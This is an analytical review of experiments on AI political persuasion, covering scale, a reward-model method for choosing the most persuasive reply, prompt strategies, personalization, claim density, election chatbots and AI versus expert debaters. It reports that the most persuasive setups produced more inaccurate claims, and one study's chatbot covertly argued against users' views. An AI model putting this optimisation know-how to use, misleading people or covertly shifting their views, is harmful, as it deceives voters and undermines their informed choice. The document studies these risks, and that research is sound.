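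The experiments followed the standard design, except that persuadees also explained their first rating in writing. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Software randomly chose the model, the instructions in its prompt and whether it received facts about the persuadee. In the later experiments, it also chose whether the model had extra help with persuasion. Random assignment let the researchers measure the effect of each feature, averaged over the others. The table shows how much each feature added to the persuasive effect, in points on the 0–100 scale.

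| What changed | Added effect | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | +1.59 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | about 8.8 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, proprietary models | +0.63 | 9.8 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personalization | +0.43 | 8.5 |

### Model scale

The researchers measured a model's scale by the number of arithmetic operations in its initial training. The largest model, Grok-3, used roughly 64,000 times as many as the smallest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Companies don't publish these figures for their proprietary models, so the researchers used outside estimates, mostly from the research organization Epoch AI.

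Large models usually also get better training after the initial stage, which makes it hard to tell how much size alone contributes. To separate the two, the researchers trained open models further on the same 100,000 everyday conversations. Among these models, a tenfold increase in scale added 1.83 points to the change in opinion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The smallest Qwen model moved opinion by 1.2 points, which might have been chance, while Llama 3.1 405B moved it by 8.7.

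A fixed gain for every tenfold increase still means that each further gain takes more computation than the last. If gaining 1.6 points takes ten times the original computation, gaining another 1.6 takes a hundred times. In the 2024 experiment on static messages, which some of the same researchers ran, larger models soon stopped gaining. Scale seems to help more in conversation, but this is less certain than the straight line in the published graph suggests. A curved line predicted the open models' results slightly better, but not by enough for the researchers to prefer it. If the true relationship flattens out, their forecast that a model 100 times larger would gain 3.19 points is too high.

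Among proprietary models, scale made no reliable difference to persuasiveness (+0.32 points, interval −1.18 to 1.85). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive of them at 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are both probably much larger.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached only 8.6 points. Outsiders believe the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. Hackenburg and colleagues put the gap at 3.50 points and concluded that post-training can add more persuasiveness than a hundredfold increase in scale. But that figure includes conversations in which both versions had help from the reward model described below. Without that help the gap was 3.15 points, almost the same as the forecast for a hundredfold increase. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that one update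 within eight months added about as much persuasiveness as a hundredfold increase in scale was forecast to add.

### Training a model to persuade

OpenAI did not say what it had changed in GPT-4o, so the researchers also tried two methods of their own on Llama models. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trained a model to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

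The second method used a reward model, a separate model that predicts which reply will persuade most:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, along with how far each persuadee's opinion had moved.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict the change in opinion.
3. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
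4. The reward model scored them all, and the persuadee saw only the reply with the highest score.

This resembles the knockout tournament in the Reddit experiment, except that the judge had learned from measured changes of opinion. The persuading model generates many versions of each reply and the judge chooses between them, without any change to the persuading model itself.

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, a 51% increase. This is the largest gain from post-training that the study's abstract reports, and it made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The effect of Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 50 times larger, rose 28%, from 7.6 to 9.8 points.

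The researchers warn that people with little computing power could use this method to build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on proprietary models. The concern is reasonable, but the small Llama model relied on a trained copy of GPT-4o to judge its replies at every turn, and the training required tens of thousands of conversations with measured results. Someone without money would need to obtain a reward model from elsewhere or build a cheaper one, which the experiments did not test.

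Reward models helped proprietary models much less. They made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, where they chose among 20 replies. Proprietary models may produce more uniform replies, which would give the reward model less to choose from. The researchers consider their method a lower bound on the possible gains, because the reward model compared only replies written under the same prompt. Choosing between a story and a list of statistics, for example, might have worked better.

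### Prompts and persuasion strategies

Each model received one of eight prompts. One told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and the other seven described strategies from research on political persuasion. The table compares the effects of those seven with the effect of the basic prompt across all the experiments. It also shows how many fact-checkable claims the models made per conversation in the third experiment.

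| Prompt | Difference from basic prompt | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Information: give many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate: use techniques from UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic: be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |
| Storytelling: share experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | 6.9 |
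| Moral reframing: appeal to the persuadee's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: ask and listen first, then argue | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Political scientists developed several of these strategies because they doubted that facts change minds on issues tied to people's identity. The information prompt's success is evidence against that view and is consistent with the experiments in which GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories mainly by offering facts.

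However, the table doesn't show that storytelling or deep canvassing is weak in general. The researchers point out that people may find a machine's stories and sympathy less convincing than a person's. Deep canvassing comes from long doorstep conversations, and a model that uses its first turns to ask questions has few left for arguments in a chat of at most ten turns.

### Personalization

A common worry about AI persuasion is that models will tailor arguments to each individual, as the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have done in the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. The researchers tried three ways of doing this:

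- They put the persuadee's initial rating and written reasons into the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations that came with such information and nine further facts, including age, gender, education and party.
- They gave the same information to the reward model, so that it could pick the best reply for that particular person.

On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, or about 5%. No method added a full point. In the first round of conversations, simply putting the information into the prompt made almost no difference.

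The 2025 experiments could detect an effect of half a point from tailoring arguments to the individual, and they found one of roughly that size. They are much better evidence than the GPT-4 debates, which were too small to settle the question. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments, so the small benefit suggests that an argument that works on one person usually works on others too.

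The earlier worry was therefore probably exaggerated, at least for political conversations like these. The July preprint made this point in its abstract with the phrase "Contrary to popular concerns". The version in *Science* dropped the phrase and concludes that personalization makes models more persuasive, but by less than other methods do. The researchers also note that a small effect can matter when a campaign reaches very many people.

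The 0.43 points is only the added effect of knowing personal facts about the persuadee in advance, since models without those facts could still read what the persuadee wrote during the chat and answer their objections. The experiments didn't test a model that had talked to someone for months or had a detailed picture of their personality.

### Conversations and static messages

Some participants read a persuasive message of about 200 words instead of having a conversation. Conversations moved opinion further than messages did, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. The researchers report these advantages as 41% and 52%. The 52% matches the 6.9-point effect they give for GPT-4.5's messages, but 2.94 points is 48% of the 6.1 points they give for GPT-4o's messages. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

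Earlier, smaller studies had found little or no benefit from conversation, and the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues was inconclusive. These experiments randomly assigned the same model to converse or write a message on the same issues, so the difference must come from the format.

The advantage of conversation over a static message may not come from the exchange itself. A nine-minute conversation gives a person far more text, more arguments and more time to think than a 200-word message. A fairer test of interaction would compare a conversation with a static text of equal length. It would show whether models persuade by answering objections or just by saying more, though the result would matter little to a campaign, since few people would read a leaflet for nine minutes.

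### Claim density

The information prompt's success led the researchers to measure each conversation's claim density, which is its total number of claims and not a rate per word, so longer conversations usually have higher values. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from about 669,000 messages in more than 91,000 conversations, an average of 0.70 per message. On a test set of 198 messages, its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

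Prompts that produced more claims were usually more persuasive. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts, even though they were repeated over several rounds of conversations. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

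The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in persuasiveness could be explained by claim density. They predicted the number of claims each combination of model, training, prompt and personalization would produce, then tested how well that number alone predicted the combination's average effect on opinion, compared with the best prediction they could make from all the features together. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation that could be explained, and for 75% among proprietary models. These figures describe differences in average effect between combinations, not why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

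### Whether the claims did the persuading

The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, so the information prompt caused some of the extra persuasion. They did not randomly assign the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may also make a model write more, ask fewer questions, sound more expert or stay closer to the issue. Any of these could have changed people's opinions, so the design does not fully support the researchers' description of claim density as a "key mechanism".

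Some of their own results suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. In the third experiment, the norms and debate prompts produced almost the same number of claims, but the debate prompt moved opinion about 2 points further. The norms prompt also did slightly worse than the basic prompt despite producing nearly three times as many claims. The content of the claims must therefore matter too. A statistic on the cost of a policy may persuade people more than a poll on how many others support it.

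The reward model's effect is even harder to explain by the number of claims alone. For the Llama models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would add about 0.35 points, but its actual benefit was 2.32 points, more than six times as much. It probably also chose replies that were better in ways a count of claims doesn't measure.

A direct test would randomly assign the same model to make many or few claims in messages of equal length and style. This is hard to arrange with prompts. In *Just the facts*, the later experiment on conspiracy beliefs, the model made 26.2 claims per conversation under the standard prompt and still made 7.1 under a prompt that ruled out facts. That prompt also cut the model's output from 1,226 words to 829. Another prompt, which asked for short replies, halved the number of words but cut claims by only a third. Combining such conditions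 can help separate the effects of length and claims.

Claims are probably a major reason these models persuade. People who felt they had learned more also changed their opinions more, and claim density later predicted differences among human persuaders too. But the experiments don't show exactly how much claims contribute.

Newer models may make still more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message from a newer model that was given a persuasion prompt from the 2025 study and argued for 60 of the same statements. That is nearly three times the earlier average of 0.70. The earlier average includes very small models and prompts that discouraged facts, which explains part of the increase.

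### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. The average was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. For the most persuasive models, the information prompt lowered the share of accurate claims considerably:

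| Model | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model cut the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised that share by 4.9 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

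Newer and larger models were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years before GPT-4.5.

When a model makes more claims and a smaller share of them are accurate, the number of false claims can rise much more than the drop in accuracy suggests. If the March 2025 GPT-4o made 25 claims with the information prompt and 62% were accurate, the persuadee would read about 15 accurate claims and between nine and ten inaccurate ones. If it made 10 claims and 78% were accurate, they would read about eight accurate claims and two inaccurate ones.

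The GPT-4.5 results also show how uncertain these percentages are. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 scored 16 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, which is more than the gap between the prompts in either experiment. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore safer than comparisons between experiments. The fact-checkers had tested the automated ratings only on messages from the August 2024 GPT-4o, so the ratings may be less reliable for other models.

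Inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information. This increased inaccurate claims by 2.5 points but did not make the model more persuasive (−0.73 points, not statistically significant). Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The first test is weak because the instruction barely changed how often the model was wrong. Together, though, the results suggest that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of solid ones and adds doubtful ones.

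The study found that the types of model and prompt that persuaded people most tended to be less accurate, but it did not show that a false argument persuades better than a true one. LSE's press release, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), therefore goes too far in saying that the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, took the results as evidence of an extensive threat of misinformation. The danger is real even if falsehoods don't persuade better, since a campaign that only wants to win votes has little reason to sacrifice persuasiveness for accuracy.

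### Using every method together

Finally, the researchers estimated how persuasive an AI could be with the best combination of model, training, prompt and personalization. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations would persuade most, and selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Each prediction came from data that excluded that conversation, which prevented the method from picking people who happened to change their minds a lot.

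These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the statement, the effect was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conversations.

A real campaign would probably achieve less, since it could not pay people for their attention. The researchers add that there may be psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. But they expect that models could outperform even elite human persuaders, because a model can produce relevant information almost instantly during a conversation. The experiments did not test this prediction, since they included no human persuaders.

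## Elections and political campaigns, 2025–2026

The experiments so far measured opinions on policies, quiz answers or belief in conspiracy theories. An election campaign needs to win votes for its candidate, which is harder. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether talking to a model could shift people's preferences between the candidates in three real elections.

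### The three election experiments

The US experiment took place before the 2024 presidential election and had more than 2,000 participants. Each participant talked for about six minutes with a randomly assigned chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point preference scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. When the researchers repeated the experiment during the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections, the shifts were about 10 points. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the chatbots could move people in either direction.

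A shift in preference is not the same as a change of vote. On a scale where 100 means full support for Harris, someone who moves from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. David Rand, a senior author of the study, therefore also described the results in terms of voting intentions. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports his estimates:

| Election | Shift among the other side's supporters | Reported a changed voting intention |
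|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 3.9 points | about 1 in 25 |
| Canada, 2025 | about 10 points | about 1 in 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | about 10 points | about 1 in 10 |

The US effect may have been smaller because Americans already knew a lot about Trump and had firm opinions of him, but the experiments were not designed to test this. The researchers also asked people how they would vote but did not check how they voted. When they contacted the US participants again a month later, about a third of the effect (roughly 1.3 points) remained. A campaign would therefore have to hold its conversations close to election day or repeat them.

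It is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign, partly because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release on Nature Asia (2025). Knowing this could have reduced the effect by putting people on their guard, or increased it by making them want to please the researchers.

Facts and evidence, such as arguments about policy, were more persuasive than arguments about a candidate's personality, but the models' claims were not always accurate. In all three countries, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those on the other side, as Nature Asia also notes. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, attributes the difference to gaps in the models'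 knowledge. Two campaigns could therefore use the same model with the same instructions to be truthful, and one side's voters would still hear more false claims. This problem is separate from the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy in the 2025 experiments.

### Comparison with campaign advertising

Bailey and Torres write that the 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, which puts that average at about one point. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) also found small effects in 59 randomized experiments, regardless of an advertisement's context, message, sender or receiver.

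However, the conversations lasted six minutes, while an advertisement usually lasts 30 or 60 seconds. The chatbot gained about 0.65 points per minute of a voter's attention, while a one-minute advertisement with an average effect would gain about one. This suggests that much of the chatbot's advantage came from having people's attention for longer, although six advertisements would probably gain less than six points because each repetition helps less.

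*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with campaign videos. In its first experiment, in December 2024, 5,198 Prolific participants either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the idea, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video raised support by about the same amount, 0.363 and 0.349 points on a five-point scale. Five weeks later, about 57% of each effect remained. Telling people that the chatbot was human instead of an AI made no difference.

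Because three minutes is long for a campaign video, a second experiment with 5,267 participants used real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the chatbot. The advertisements and the chatbot raised the share of supporters by almost the same amount, though the advertisements did 0.059 points better on the five-point scale.

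These results are hard to reconcile with the fourfold advantage in the election study. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues prompted the chatbot to listen, build rapport and acknowledge emotions, based on training material for doorstep canvassers. A similar prompt was the least persuasive of the eight that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Claude also wrote only about 280 words in a typical conversation in the second experiment. The videos were also persuasive, at least in the first experiment, where Chen and colleagues had chosen the teacher's video because it had worked well in earlier research.

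### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much a campaign would pay for each additional supporter. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the chance that reaching them changes their mind.

For advertisements, Chen and colleagues started with the immigration experiment, where the teacher's video raised the share of people in favor by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. They used the later figure. Because participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which reduced the effect from 5 points to 0.05, or one person in 2,000. Campaign professionals put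 the price at $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view, so each new supporter would cost $100.

For chatbots, the researchers assumed that the whole 5-point effect would carry over to real life, so one in 20 conversations would gain a supporter. They tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot and measured the cost of each. In the first, they spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 per conversation. Running the model added about 5 cents each.

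| Method | Cost per person reached | People reached per new supporter | Cost per new supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 2,000 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 20 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 20 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid Prolific participants | $2.39 | 20 | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper in the table, but this depends on the assumption that advertisements lose 99% of their effect outside the experiment and chatbots lose none. At 5 cents per view and a 5-point effect, advertising would cost $1 per supporter if the whole effect survived. If 2% survived, it would cost $50, about the same as the cheapest chatbot method. If 14% survived, which was the median expert's estimate, it would cost about $7. Google's price range of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views would make advertising cheaper still. If chatbots also kept only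 14% of their effect, their cost would rise to between $340 and $530 per supporter.

Chen and colleagues chose these assumptions to avoid overstating the case for advertising, and they acknowledge that the assumptions may overstate the effect of chatbots. The people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than the Prolific participants were. Someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is at least paying attention, while someone waiting for a video to start may not be, so it is reasonable to expect chatbots to lose less, but a difference of 100 to 1 is hard to justify. The "supporters" in this calculation had only been persuaded to support one immigration policy, and changing someone's vote for a candidate may cost much more.

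### The exposure problem

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps: a person receives a message, then accepts or rejects it. Laboratory experiments measure only the second step, because researchers pay participants to receive the message. Real campaigns spend most of their effort on getting voters' attention.

Suppose a state has 3 million voters. One campaign runs a chatbot that changes the votes of 5 in 100 people who talk to it, and another runs an advertisement that changes the vote of 1 in 1,000 people who see it.

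| Method | People reached | Votes changed per 1,000 reached | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 20,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Advertisement | 2,000,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

The chatbot is 50 times as persuasive but gains half as many votes. To gain as many, it would have to talk to 40,000 people. If 1% of the people it texted were willing to talk, the campaign would have to text 4 million people, which is more than the number of voters in the state. A better model could also do this, but it would have to change the votes of 10% of the people it talked to.

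Chen and colleagues found the same problem in their own figures. A month of YouTube advertising could reach an estimated 42 million people and gain 21,000 supporters even if only 1% of the effect survived. Recruiting every active Prolific user in the United States, about 110,000 people, would gain 5,500. Meta has a much larger audience, but of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, only 73 wrote two or more messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. The researchers suspect this is the most such advertising could achieve, because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other organizations.

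Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 article that pieces of online content differ far more in how many people see them than in how strongly they persuade each viewer, so exposure can matter more than persuasiveness when the aim is to influence a whole population.

### AI text messages in the 2026 campaigns

Campaigns already send voters many text messages, and some companies now sell chatbots that answer the replies. The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired a company called Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The message introduced a "virtual assistant" and invited questions about Taylor's record. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that, according to Defend Our Courts,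 more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied.

The chatbot probably had little to do with Taylor's easy win, although Deseret News (2026) describes it as helping "get her across the finish line". If 1 in 25 of the 10,000 people who replied had changed their vote, as in the US election experiment, Taylor would have gained about 400 votes. Undecided voters may be easier to persuade, and at the Canadian and Polish rate of 1 in 10 she would have gained 1,000. Even these figures are probably too high, because many people who reply to a text will not go on to have a six-minute conversation.

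Other companies' figures are similar. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said that 5–10% of people respond to the company's texts and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more messages, which would be 5 to 20 of every 1,000 people texted. But he also said that the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1% of the texts, well below the 5–10% response rate. Both claims can be true if most replies never become conversations, for instance because people only ask the sender to stop, or if the company texted the same people more than once.

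Use of these systems grew before the midterm elections in November. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, told Javaid that the company worked with ten campaigns in 2025, was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, and had reached about half that number by July. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns as still experimenting with the technology, mostly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Convos also gives its clients reports on the questions and complaints voters raise most often, which might be useful even if the chatbot changed nobody's vote.

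The companies have good reason to keep the messages short. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that voters have begun to ignore campaign texts and that newer phones can filter them out of the main inbox. Convos advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. This may get more replies, but it is very different from the long, fact-filled answers that moved opinion most in the 2025 experiments. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. Convos says anecdotal evidence suggests that some people are more willing to reply when they know this.

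None of these news reports independently measures whether the texts changed votes. All the figures on replies and conversations come from the companies that sell the chatbots or the groups that hire them. A campaign could measure the effect by leaving a random group of voters out of the texting and surveying both groups afterwards. But Santalucia says his industry's clients are reluctant to discuss their use of AI publicly, so the results of any such tests may never be published. The closest evidence is Kalla's eight-week experiment, in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' political views and barely changed those views.

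Voters can also ask an ordinary chatbot about the election themselves, which avoids the exposure problem. In an October survey by the Pew Research Center, only 8% of American adults said they had used chatbots for election information during the 2026 campaign, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. The newspaper also reports a Yale study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users in 35 states with Senate races, in which 36% asked a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. When users described their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The Yale researchers did not assess whether the recommendations were accurate or politically biased. No campaign controls the chatbot's instructions in these conversations, so any influence on the vote depends on how its developer trained it to answer.

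## Models against expert persuaders, 2025–2026

In 2019, IBM's debating system, Project Debater, debated whether governments should subsidize preschool with Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. Natarajan argued against subsidies and won. Audience support for them fell from 79% to 62%, and opposition rose from 13% to 30%. But 58% of the audience thought Project Debater's speech had the richer content, while 20% chose Natarajan's.

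Language models later did better against experts. GPT-4's messages rivaled those of professional persuaders in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, but that experiment used static messages. Llama 3.1 405B won about half its debates in the study by Belluzzo and colleagues, but spectators judged the results. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had experts and models hold live text conversations with the people they were trying to persuade. Their experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026. The first three studies measured opinions, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

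The researchers described their results more narrowly over time. In a March talk in Cambridge, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, Hackenburg (2026) previewed them as "superhuman persuasion". The June article had a plainer title but concluded that the question was no longer whether AI can out-persuade humans. The revised version's title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limits the claim to the only medium the experiments tested.

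### The human persuaders

Study 1 compared the AI with random laypeople, selected laypeople and elite debaters. Study 2 brought back 43 of the debaters after coaching, and Study 3 used professional canvassers. The table shows how the researchers paid and prepared each group. The figures for the coached debaters include what they received in Study 1.

| Group | People | Conversations | Hourly pay | Paid preparation | Practice conversations |
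|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 1,108 | £12 | none | none |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 993 | £24 | none | about 13 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | £140 | none | none |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | £30 | 8 hours | about 5 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | 1,081 | £30 | 16 hours | about 25 |

The random laypeople were Prolific workers chosen to represent the UK population. They worked on much the same terms as the human persuaders in the 2025 quiz experiment, including a £10 bonus for the top tenth, so they help in comparing the new results with the older ones.

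The selected laypeople came from the three-week elimination tournament, which included 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 persuadees. After each round, the workers with the highest estimated persuasive ability advanced. The finalists and the debaters could win prizes of £250 to £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effect relative to the AI's, so someone who matched the AI would have earned about £15 a conversation. The selected laypeople averaged about £8 and the debaters about £8.50.

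The debaters included four world champions and 11 continental champions, and had competed for almost nine years on average. The researchers chose debaters because they train to produce many facts quickly, and earlier experiments had found that arguments full of facts change opinions on policy most. The debaters had three weeks' notice and voted on which ten UK policy statements all the persuaders would argue for. These included statements that the country should keep the monarchy, raise the state pension age or allow more immigration. Each statement also named a drawback, such as the strain immigration might put on public services.

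The canvassers earned by far the most per hour and could win the same prizes, but they had less preparation than the debaters. They had the statements for a week, but received no paid research time or practice and had no say in the choice of issues. The task was also unfamiliar, because they worked for a fundraising firm and were used to asking for donations in person, not typing arguments about the pension age to a stranger. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about professional persuaders in general than their thousands of past conversations might suggest.

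The studies used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, though not every study used every model. All the models received the information prompt, the most persuasive of the eight prompts compared in the 2025 experiments. The results for "the AI" are averages over several models, so the best one, Claude Opus 4.6, did better than the average.

### The size of the lead

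The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. The effects in the table are in points on the 0–100 scale, relative to the active control group.

| Persuader | Persuasive effect | 95% confidence interval | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 3.3 to 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.4 to 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.8 to 8.7 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 6.8 to 9.7 | 4.6 |
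| Coached debaters | 9.7 | 7.7 to 11.8 | 4.1 |
| AI, average of Studies 1 and 2 | 13.9 | – | – |

The leads don't equal 13.9 minus each group's effect because the researchers calculated them in two ways. The first four compare a group with the AI's average over all three studies, which works out at about 12.9 points. The last compares the coached debaters only with the AI they competed against in Study 2. The AI was clearly ahead of the elite debaters by either method, but its lead was 6.0 points instead of 4.6 when the researchers compared them only with the AI in Study 1.

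The AI's persuasive effect was about 2.7 times that of random laypeople, but only about 1.6 times that of elite debaters and 1.4 times that of coached ones. Comparing the AI only with ordinary crowd workers would have made its advantage over skilled people look much larger than it was.

Differences in natural ability may explain only about half of the 2.5-point gap between random and selected laypeople. The researchers estimated that persuasiveness within a group had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. If that is right, choosing the best tenth would raise the average by about 1.2 points. The selected group also had higher pay, larger prizes and more practice, which probably account for much of the rest.

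The lead held on all ten issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. The researchers split persuadees by 14 characteristics, such as age and politics, and found a significant lead in 46 of the 49 subgroups. Only two characteristics clearly changed the size of the lead. It was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a statement (the 25th percentile of initial ratings) and 3.7 among those who began fairly supportive (the 75th percentile). People who already agree have less room to move, which narrows the gap between a good persuader and a very good one. The lead was also larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among the better informed (5.4).

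### Whether any individual matched the AI

The researchers estimated an effect for each human persuader in Studies 1 and 2, since a few individuals might be far more persuasive than average. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the 43 returning debaters each had one from before coaching and one from after. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

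This result is weaker than it sounds. Most persuaders had between about 8 and 25 conversations, and persuadees differ greatly in how much they change their views. If those changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 18 conversations would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. To avoid mistaking luck for skill, the researchers used a method that pulls each persuader's estimate towards their group's average, and pulls more strongly the less the group's members seem to differ. The estimated differences were so small that no estimate could end up far from the group average.

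The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without this adjustment. Only three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's (one-sided test, 5% level). If every human had been as persuasive as the AI, chance would have produced about 16. This is strong evidence that the humans as a whole were less persuasive, but one or two may still have been more persuasive than the AI. The researchers estimated that a new persuader from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI, though this estimate again depends on how little persuaders seemed to differ.

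### What coaching achieved

Human players of board games have improved by studying AI systems that beat them. To see whether persuaders could do the same, the researchers gave the returning debaters a coaching tool built around the AI they had lost to. It let them:

- practice against the AI and read the prompt that told it how to argue;
- reread their own conversations from Study 1, with a note of how far each had moved the other person;
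- stop at any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have written.

The debaters used the tool in two four-hour sessions, then argued the same issues again for the same rewards. They wrote about 10 more words per message than before (19%) and made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation (54%). Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

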